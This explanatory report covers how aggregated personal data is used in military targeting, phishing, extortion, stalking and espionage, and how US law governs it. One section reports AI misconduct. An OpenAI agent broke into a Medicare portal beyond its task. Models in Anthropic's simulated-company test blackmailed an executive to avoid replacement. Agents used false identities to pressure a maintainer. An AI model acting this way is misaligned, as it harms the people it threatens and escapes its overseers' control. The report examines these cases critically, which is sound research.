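The Pentagon has not released the investigation. In October 2026, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they intended to hold it until after the November elections. *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, the Iranian news agency ABNA's summary of a Newsweek analysis, said it was still unpublished about nine months after the strike.

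In September, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the United States had not adequately verified intelligence that a senior commander was at the site before acting on it. It judged this reckless, which is more serious than negligence, because US forces knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian.

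These accounts agree that old data and people's failure to check it led to the strike, but they leave the role of AI unsettled. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. According to ABNA's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of the Armed Services Committee said she had no reason to believe AI was involved in targeting in Iran at all, but needed to know for certain. No public evidence shows that AI chose the school without a person's approval.

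### Can better data spare civilians?

The Minab strike is a strong argument for combining more data, since a US government system already held information that could have saved the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. After the strike, Palantir reportedly built tools that re-examine old intelligence for signs that a site is not a valid target.

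Personal data can also clear someone. In August 2021, the US military watched Zemari Ahmadi for about eight hours as he drove around Kabul and loaded containers into his car. Analysts thought he was preparing a bombing, and a drone strike killed him and nine others, including seven children. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group, and the containers held water. Linking the car to his employer would have given analysts an innocent explanation for most of what they saw.

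Connecting records can also create false suspicion. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system with access to intercepted signals and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* adds that enemies have a growing incentive to plant false data for such systems to find.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) addresses whether AI targeting has reduced civilian deaths in practice. Shabibi worked with the monitoring group Airwars to examine alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017.

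| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase. More deaths per strike account for the rest. Maven didn't necessarily cause either change, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they can't establish that it made them more dangerous.

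Larry Lewis, who founded a center on AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, told Newsweek that targeting tools can speed up existing errors if nobody reviews their output properly. He argues that sparing civilians requires tools designed for that purpose. Palantir's new checks may be such tools, but a useful test of them would need to count the schools and homes they catch among targets officers have already approved.

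## What could criminals and foreign spies do with the same data?

Criminals also use combined data to find people to kill, and did so before LLMs were in common use. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes a case from 2018, when the FBI was investigating the drug lord known as El Chapo.

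A person connected to a cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out some who might interest the cartel, including an FBI official who worked there. The hacker used the official's phone number to get the phone's location and call records, then used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. According to the FBI agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate possible informants and witnesses, and killed some of them.

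The evidence is second-hand, and the published version of the audit gives no names or death toll. It is also unclear how the hacker got the phone data. The auditors write of "compromising" the phone, but Reuters corrected the headline of *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025), changing "hacked phones" to "used phone data".

AI could now do some of the hacker's work, such as searching the video for the official or suggesting names for the faces. But the cartel would still have needed the phone records and access to the cameras, and getting those was probably harder than analyzing them.

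Some criminals need even less. The auditors also describe the head of an organized crime family who suspected an employee of informing for the FBI. He searched the employee's call log for numbers that might belong to law enforcement. A boss with one suspect doesn't need a model for this, though a model could check a long log in minutes.

### Personalized phishing

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one recipient, for example by mentioning a current project. Tailoring messages to thousands of people used to take too long.

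*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could write scam emails tailored to individuals. The study divided 101 volunteers into four groups. One group received an ordinary scam email, and another received an email written by human experts. For the other two, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, built a profile and wrote a separate email, with some human help in one group. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88 percent of the people. More than half of the recipients clicked on the AI's emails, about the same share as for the experts' emails.

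Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI's emails could be between about 34 and 74 percent. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, so the trial did not compare AI with a person who researches each target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates in a journal, so it does not add new evidence.

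A much larger trial, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), found a lower rate. The researchers emailed about 7,700 university employees as part of the university's security training. Their system used small models running on their own hardware. Starting with only an email address, it read up to five web pages about the person and wrote a message.

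| Trial | Ordinary phishing | Personalized by AI | Written by people for the target or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% clicked | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 4% | 10% | 24% |

The 10 percent figure is the better guide to what a criminal could expect from a large campaign. The university had warned its employees about phishing a week before the first emails, while Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing. More capable models might exceed 10 percent, because people who wrote to each target by hand reached 24 percent. They sent only 100 emails, however.

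Writing those 100 emails took nearly 12 hours, which at $15 an hour comes to about $7.50 per click. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. A click is only the first step in an attack, though, and the researchers did not try to steal passwords. The university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through. This may not have mattered much, because the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

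### When personal details backfire

More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. In the university trial, about 12 percent of employees with little or moderate public information clicked, compared with about 6 percent of those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and drifted from the concrete facts. People with a large public presence may also be more careful.

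For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write each of them eight phishing emails at four levels of detail. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace, and the most detailed named a coworker and a shared project. Each step up in detail made an email 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds that the worker would choose to click by 28 percent, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest.

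The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers show only what they said they would do. They commented that details matching their routine made an email believable, while wrong or vague ones made them suspicious. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI-generated emails based on public social media posts. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalization, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

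Francia's participants had supplied the facts themselves, but a criminal who relies on a data broker's file will get some facts wrong. An email that congratulates Joan on a job she never had may make her suspicious. Errors in broker files may therefore give people some protection, though nobody seems to have measured it.

### Scams that last for weeks

In a romance scam, the criminal builds a relationship with the target before asking for money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia. Many were trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. At one site, 87 percent of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust.

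Workers use the first conversations to learn a person's job, city, family, daily schedule and investment experience, and their bosses then decide whether the person is worth pursuing. Purchased records could supply many of those details before the first message. This is an inference, but insiders have described the gangs' use of LLMs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also describes a chatbot service, marketed to romance scammers, that had more than 10,000 users a month and offered Claude for emotionally intelligent replies.

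Gressel and colleagues also ran a week-long trial in which 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one an LLM, believing both were human. The LLM earned more trust, and 46 percent of participants did what it asked, compared with 18 percent for the human. Those percentages represent only about ten people and four people, and no participant lost money. But the result suggests that gangs could replace much of their forced labor with LLMs. This would spare future workers, but it would also leave fewer people who could escape and tell investigators what they had seen.

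### Sorting stolen files for extortion

In 2018 a hacker stole the therapy records of tens of thousands of patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 he demanded a ransom. When the company did not pay, he emailed patients individually to demand 200 euros in bitcoin. He sent everyone the same demand, so he did not need to read their records.

AI makes it practical to tailor an extortion threat to each victim. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its agent for programmers, against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped the criminal break in, then sorted the stolen files and picked out thousands of records about individuals, including medical and financial details. It also used the victims' finances to suggest ransom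 demands of $75,000 to about $500,000, and wrote ransom notes that cited each organization's own figures and legal risks.

A gigabyte of plain text contains about 170 million words, which would take one person more than five years to read full-time. A model priced like GPT-6 Luna could read it for about $22. Information in stolen files used to stay partly hidden because the thief could not search them thoroughly. He might never have found a patient's diagnosis on page 80,000, and so never have contacted the patient.

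Anthropic's account shows that a criminal used AI in this way, but it does not report how many victims paid, so the criminal's earnings are unknown. The plans that Claude drafted also included extorting individuals, such as an organization's donors, but there is no public evidence that the criminal did so. Anthropic discovered the operation because it ran on the company's own service, then banned the accounts. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids the risk of being detected and banned by an AI provider.

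Anthropic also found a member of a Russian-language hacking forum using Claude to profile people from logs that malicious software had copied from their computers. The profiles ranked each person's interests by the websites they visited most. The forum member was demonstrating the method to others, and Anthropic does not identify anyone criminals attacked with it.

### Stalking and doxxing

A stalker usually knows the victim's name and may need only one more fact, such as an address. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire bought Amy Boyer's workplace address from an online investigation company, then went there and killed her. In 2025 a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home. According to an FBI affidavit, the suspect had a notebook that listed 11 people-search websites.

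Doxxing means publishing private information about someone, often to expose them to harassment. In 2021 a Catholic news site used purchased phone data to report that a senior church official had used a gay dating app, and he resigned. The data had no names, but the site could link one of the phones to him because it had been at his home and his office. The site had to combine several records to identify him, but it did not need an LLM.

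At least one stalking case has involved AI. Prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a man with giving chatbots a professor's home address and other personal details, then having them pose as her and invite strangers to her house. He agreed to plead guilty in 2025. The chatbots let him harass her through people who believed they were talking to her, though they did not find her address.

In 2024, two Harvard students showed how AI could also help find someone. They connected camera glasses to a face search website, an LLM and people-search sites, and used them to identify strangers in public. They published examples but no success rate, and kept the code private.

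AI probably helps a stalker most when he does not know the victim's name. The victim could be a woman he saw on a train or someone who writes under a pseudonym. LLMs can sometimes match anonymous accounts to real people. No one has reliably counted how often this happens.

### Finding people open to pressure

Foreign intelligence services can buy data as easily as advertisers can, apart from recent legal limits on sales to some countries. In 2023 researchers at Duke University asked 12 US data brokers for records on American military personnel. They bought some for as little as 12 cents a person, with names, home addresses and details about health, finances, religion and children. Some brokers sold to them even when they used a website with an Asian domain name. At 12 cents each, records on all 1.3 million active-duty personnel would cost about $156,000.

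The study showed that a stranger could buy the data, but not that a foreign service had done so. Foreign services have stolen similar records. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background check files on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The files covered debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. US prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military with the Equifax theft.

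For a recruiter, the background checks show who has access to secrets, the credit files may show who is in financial trouble, and a broker's file can show where that person lives now. A missing record can also expose an intelligence officer. After the 2015 theft, the CIA reportedly withdrew officers from Beijing because China could compare the stolen personnel files with the names of embassy staff and notice who was missing from the files.

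In 2020 *Foreign Policy* reported, citing unnamed former officials, that China had used stolen data to identify undercover CIA officers in Africa and Europe. There seems to be no public case of an intelligence service recruiting someone because of a data broker's file. An LLM could rank a million people by their debts and grievances, but debt does not make someone willing to spy. Someone the recruiter misjudges may also report the approach. US agencies monitor the credit records of employees with access to secrets, so they can sometimes notice financial trouble before a recruiter does.

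Combined data can expose informants as well as potential recruits. Lawfare, a website on national security law, cites the loss of US informants in Beirut in 2011. The Associated Press reported at the time that Hezbollah had looked for phones that people used rarely, briefly and from the same few places. Lawfare also mentions Iran's use of home security cameras in Israel and Russia's use of a similar technique to choose targets in Kyiv.

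The evidence that spies use LLMs is newer and more limited. Anthropic reported that a user, probably connected to the Chinese state, had used Claude for nine months in cyberattacks on Vietnam. The attacker seems to have broken into telephone companies and government databases, whose data would be useful for tracking people, but Anthropic does not describe what happened to the data.

The Justice Department's Inspector General found the FBI's plans for such threats inadequate and had warned in 2022 that its response was "disjointed and inconsistent". The FBI said it would take corrective action but neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. The Inspector General has since begun a department-wide review, the *Audit of the U.S. Department of Justice’s Efforts to Mitigate the Effects*. Local police face similar risks, and MS-ISAC's *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025)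 offers them guidance on phones, radios, social media and online databases.

### Crude methods and better defenses

Most criminals have less data than a government. They cannot order a health program to hand over its files, so they have to buy data, steal it or trick people into revealing it. But they often don't need a detailed profile. In the university trial, ordinary phishing emails drew 144 clicks, and one compromised account can be enough to get into a network.

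Personalization matters more against a small organization. If 4 percent of people click on an ordinary phishing email, and each decides independently, a company with 20 employees has a 56 percent chance of at least one click. At the AI's 10 percent rate, the chance rises to 88 percent.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found that AI had caused little disruption in the criminal world. Skilled members used AI mostly for routine programming, and beginners got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI. AI had the most effect on activities that were already highly automated, such as running fake social media accounts and manipulating search results, and on some romance scams. There were also signs that AI companies' safeguards were limiting misuse.

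Anthropic, by contrast, warns that AI lets people with few skills commit sophisticated crimes. Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic chose striking cases from its own service, while Hughes and colleagues studied what was common on the forums. They did not study organized crime groups or governments, so their findings are weak evidence about the romance scam gangs, the cartel or foreign spies.

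Defenders can use the same tools. An organization could have an AI agent search for its employees online and show them what an attacker would find. Models can also screen email. In the 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate emails, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent. At that rate, someone who receives 100 legitimate emails a day would see 15 marked as phishing and might soon ignore the warnings.

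## Could an AI system exploit personal data on its own initiative?

In every case so far, a person has used software to get something they wanted. An AI system might also exploit personal data without being told to. The argument that this could happen has four premises: the system gains access to the data, it can use the data to influence people, it has a goal that this influence would serve, and nobody stops it in time.

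A goal in this sense can be a task that a person assigned, not just a wish or a feeling, as long as the system itself picks the harmful means. Suppose a debt collection company gives an agent Joan's file and tells it to recover as much money as possible. If the agent writes to Joan that her employer might like to know about her Tuesday hospital visits, it has made a threat that nobody told it to make.

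The harm requires all four premises to be true, so making any one of them false would prevent it. But one premise can help make another true. For example, an agent that can talk an administrator into sharing a password gains access through influence, and one that can mislead its supervisors gains time.

### Access

Access is the easiest condition to meet, because people grant it. An agent that answers a manager's email has to read the email, and one that processes insurance claims needs the claims database. Unless someone restricts this access, the agent can read far more than any single task requires.

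An agent can also get into files that nobody meant it to open. In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent researched public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

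The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. According to *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI told Information Age that the information consisted of internal file names and aggregate health statistics, which are totals rather than records of individuals. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal does not hold individuals' private data.

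The Australian government began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the break-in was a crime. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the portal had a vulnerability. The deputy prime minister said the main Medicare system was not affected and that the agent's visits to three other government sites seemed normal. The released documents establish much of the timeline, but the finding that the agent opened no personal records relies heavily on OpenAI's own review.

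The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent can get past a barrier without being told to. It is weaker evidence about personal data, because the agent was looking for statistics and the portal was an old system with less protection than the government's current data site.

### Influence

An agent with access to Joan's file would still need to change what she does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several LLMs with expert human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

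Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, then rated it again. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed this gap but did not close it.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to the debaters' speed and message length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

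In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. But giving up part of a small bonus is much easier than handing over a password or breaking a rule at work.

The effects also faded. Among people resurveyed five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. This fading would limit a scheme that depends on changing someone's mind permanently, but not one that needs a single action on the same day.

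### How much does personal information add?

An AI can supply many facts without a file on someone, so researchers have to compare the same AI with and without personal information to find out what a file adds.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side were 81 percent higher against GPT-4 with those facts than against a human without them.

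That figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of facing an AI. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22 percent higher than a human's, a difference that could have been due to chance. Dividing the unrounded figures, 1.812 by 1.219, gives about 1.49, so the facts themselves raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49 percent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported this gain as statistically significant, but withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The true effect could range from slightly lowering the odds to more than doubling them.

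Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test, with 76,977 people and 19 LLMs. Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

| Study | Participants | Personal information | Effect of adding it |
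|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six facts | Odds up 49% (95% range: −3% to +128%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Prior opinion and the reasons for it; in some versions, nine other facts | 0.43 points (95% range: 0.22 to 0.64) |

The two studies are consistent, because the wide range in the smaller one includes small effects. The larger study is the better guide. But GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, which left little room for facts. Personal details might matter more in such short messages, though neither study tested this.

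Other evidence is mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Wrong details can likewise make a phishing email less effective than one with no personal details. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalization. An agent that wins someone's trust may still not change what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

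Neither of the two main studies gave the AI anything close to a full profile. Knowing Joan's age and politics may not help an AI much in an argument about taxes, but knowing about her hospital visits could help it more in an appeal about her health insurance.

Aggregated data probably helps an AI agent more with choosing whom to approach than with persuading them, since a skilled argument works without personal information. An agent that wanted to get into a company's server could search staff records for the few people who control it, then look for one who is in debt. Data also makes threats possible by supplying the damaging fact about a particular person that blackmail requires.

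### Blackmail in a simulated company

*Good Models, Bad Choices* describes a 2025 test by Anthropic and outside researchers of whether LLMs would exploit personal information without being told to. The researchers gave each of 16 models access to a fictional company's email and a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model then found emails revealing that the company was adopting a global outlook and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

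Nobody told the models to blackmail him, but every model did so in at least some runs. The researchers counted an attempt only if another model judged it to be blackmail and software confirmed that the message had the right address and threatening words. *Good Models, Bad Choices* and Fortune (2025) give blackmail rates for six of the models.

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
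| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The models often acknowledged the ethical problem in their written reasoning. Grok 3 Beta wrote that using the affair was "risky and unethical" but concluded that it might be the most effective way to delay the shutdown.

Critics object that the researchers left the models few alternatives. In the scenario, the company's other decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. In an earlier version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84 percent of runs, and NDTV quotes a statement that the model's "only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". The Decoder adds that the 96 percent figure comes from a text-only version and that the researchers tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models.

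The objection is a good reason not to treat 96 percent as a forecast for ordinary offices, where an agent would rarely face such pressure and could usually ask someone for help. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. But even under threat, these six models could have accepted replacement without doing harm, and they seldom did.

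In the simulation, the model also did not have to assemble the secret from separate records, because the affair was in an inbox it was already reading. In the test by Ko and colleagues, models sometimes linked a person across two tables without being asked, but they did not use the link against anyone. There seems to be no published test of whether a model would, without instruction, put together a secret from scattered records and then exploit it.

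### Newer models and ordinary tasks

Newer models do much better on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. According to Anthropic, Claude had learned the behavior from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (Thubron, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*). Anthropic then trained its models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

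An outside study, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), found similar results when it repeated the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage with models from several companies. The models refused the espionage, and on blackmail they either refused or ran out of space while apparently heading toward a refusal. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios. The original ones have been public since 2025, so newer models may have learned to pass them.

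A model that blackmailed no one in 1,000 test runs could still have a true blackmail rate as high as about one in 330 runs.

The Medicare incident suggests a more ordinary motive. The agent faced no reported threat of replacement. It had a question about health spending, and breaking into the portal was a way to look for the answer. An agent could likewise misuse personal data because it helps with an assigned task, as in the example of Joan's debt. Training a model not to blackmail people to save itself might not prevent this.

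### Oversight

The Medicare break-in took place early on June 19, Australian time, and Australia's systems did not detect it. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, 54 days later, during a review of past agent activity. The company began that review after its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. Without the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare break-in might have gone unnoticed for longer.

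OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, at an address for public reports of security problems. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. By then three months had passed since the break-in. OpenAI said it took time to report the break-in after discovering it because it was validating and investigating the facts, ITPro reported. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

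An agent can send a blackmail message in seconds, so a review weeks later would come too late for the victim, though it could still stop the agent from blackmailing others. Preventing the first message requires either a person who checks it before it goes out or access controls that keep the agent from seeing the secret. Companies that replace staff with agents also have fewer people who might notice something wrong.

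An agent might also try to influence the people who supervise it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that an AI system with aims its developers did not intend could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Knowing that an argument comes from an AI may offer little protection. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants recognized GPT-4 as an AI about three times out of four. Those who believed they were facing an AI shifted their opinions further toward its side, though this is only a correlation.

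There seems to be no public case of an AI system exploiting aggregated personal data for its own ends outside a test. The researchers who ran the blackmail simulations said in 2025 that they had seen no evidence of such behavior in the real world. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. This is a form of manipulation, but the agents are not known to have used a profile built from combined records.

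The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring, because blackmail victims have a reason to keep quiet, and someone who gives in to a message that draws on their personal data may never learn that an AI wrote it.

### Compared with a human order

On present evidence, people who misuse AI are a greater danger than AI systems acting alone. Their motive needs no proof, because criminals already want money, and one has used Claude to sort stolen files and write ransom notes. A person can also buy missing data, open a bank account for the ransom and choose a model without safeguards. An agent acting alone has only the tools and accounts that people have given it, plus whatever it can break into.

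An AI agent acting on its own would be harder to deter than a human criminal, because it can't be imprisoned. Like a disloyal employee, it may also already have access to data that an outside thief would have to break in to get. A company's own agent, for example, may read the company's email every day.

Every copy of a model can have the same fault, whereas one employee's disloyalty usually isn't shared by his colleagues. If a model misused a private fact in one task in a million, and its copies performed 100 million tasks a day, they would cause 100 incidents a day without any criminal directing them.

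The two risks can also be hard to tell apart. The manager of the debt collection company may see that the agent recovers more money than the staff did and prefer not to ask how. A manager who did order the threats could claim the agent made them on its own initiative. Joan would receive the same message either way, so an investigator would need a record of the agent's instructions to tell which had happened.

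## What does the law allow and forbid?

US law forbids debt collectors from harassing people, so Joan could probably sue the company that threatened her, whether a manager or an AI agent came up with the threat. That rule applies to the last step, the use of her data, after an app had collected it, a broker had sold it, and software had combined and analyzed it. American law is strictest when the government forces a company to hand over records, and much looser when the government buys, combines or analyzes them. European law restricts all of these steps but mostly doesn't cover national security agencies.

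### Collection

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause to expect evidence in a specific place. But they need one only if their action counts as a "search". Since 1967, the main test has been whether the action intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

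In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation about their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they have voluntarily given that information to a company. Under this rule, called the third-party doctrine, the Constitution did not protect most of Joan's records from the police, since she had given nearly all of them to some company.

People also have little constitutional protection for what they do in public. A federal appeals court limited that rule in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the earlier stage of the Jones case about 28 days of GPS tracking. The judges reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's trips but nobody would see them all, and that together the trips revealed habits that no single trip did. A month of tracking could therefore be a search even if following one trip was not. This reasoning is called the mosaic theory,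 the legal version of the mosaic effect. The name comes from the government's argument in secrecy cases that an enemy could piece together harmless documents.

The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012, mainly because police had physically attached the device to the car. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions saying that long-term tracking violates a reasonable expectation of privacy.

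Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected that year in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that police could not know when their tracking had become a search. If 28 days is a search, is a week? Does a day of GPS tracking plus a day of phone records count as two days? If tracking becomes a search on day 20, must a court throw out the evidence from day 1? Kerr wanted judges to keep examining each step of an investigation separately and leave accumulated data to legislatures. His questions are hard to answer, but Congress has mostly not written the rules he wanted.

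In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from its wireless carrier. The Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records are so revealing and people can hardly avoid creating them. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a geofence warrant, which orders a company to search its records for phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's records. Google first gave them an hour of location data, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union. It then gave them two hours of data for nine of those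 users, including movements outside that area, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. It reasoned that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that people who use ordinary phone apps are not really choosing to share their movements. Google had warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" unless they turned on the location feature. Five justices joined this reasoning. The sixth, Neil Gorsuch, would have ruled for Chatrie because he considered the data Chatrie's property.

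The government had proposed a grace period during which police would need no warrant. The majority replied with puzzles much like Kerr's, such as whether an officer under a six-hour limit could request a morning of data and then start again half an hour later. Kerr thought such puzzles were a reason to reject the mosaic theory, but the majority treated them as a reason to protect the first hour as fully as later hours.

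Courts therefore no longer have to count hours of phone location data. They still have to decide when combining records that police can get freely, such as sightings of a car on public roads, becomes a search. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts held that using four license plate cameras at two bridges was not a search because they recorded too little, but that using enough cameras in enough places could be. A year later, a federal appeals court ruled 8–7 against Baltimore's surveillance planes. The city had argued that people appeared in the images only as anonymous dots, but the court found that police could identify them by combining the images with other information. That ruling is probably the closest American judges have come to a rule about combining data.

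### What Chatrie left open

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, and sent that question back to a lower court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held the warrant invalid because the officers chose which people to examine more closely. They first asked for the extra data and account details of all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The ruling leaves room for searches without a warrant in emergencies.

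Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence when officers relied on a warrant in good faith. Justice Samuel Alito complained in his dissent that the technique was already obsolete. In July 2025, Google moved location histories from its servers to users' phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

Other companies can give police location data. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects customers' precise locations. Police who demand that data will now normally need a warrant. It is less clear whether police can still order a search company to name everyone who typed a certain phrase, though the ruling weakens the argument that people give up their privacy by typing it.

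### Purchase

The majority opinion does not discuss purchases, so it does not settle whether police need a warrant to buy the same locations from a broker. According to Just Security, agencies argue that the warrant requirement covers only data they compel a company to produce. They have some support from a 1985 Supreme Court ruling that a detective who bought a magazine in a shop had not conducted a search, because the shop offered it to anyone. On the agencies' view, Joan cannot reasonably expect privacy in location data that any advertiser can buy.

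Critics answer that the magazine belonged to the shop, while the location data describes Joan, who is not a party to the sale. If the expectation of privacy is hers, the broker cannot give it up for her. She also loses almost as much privacy when an agency buys the data as when it demands it.

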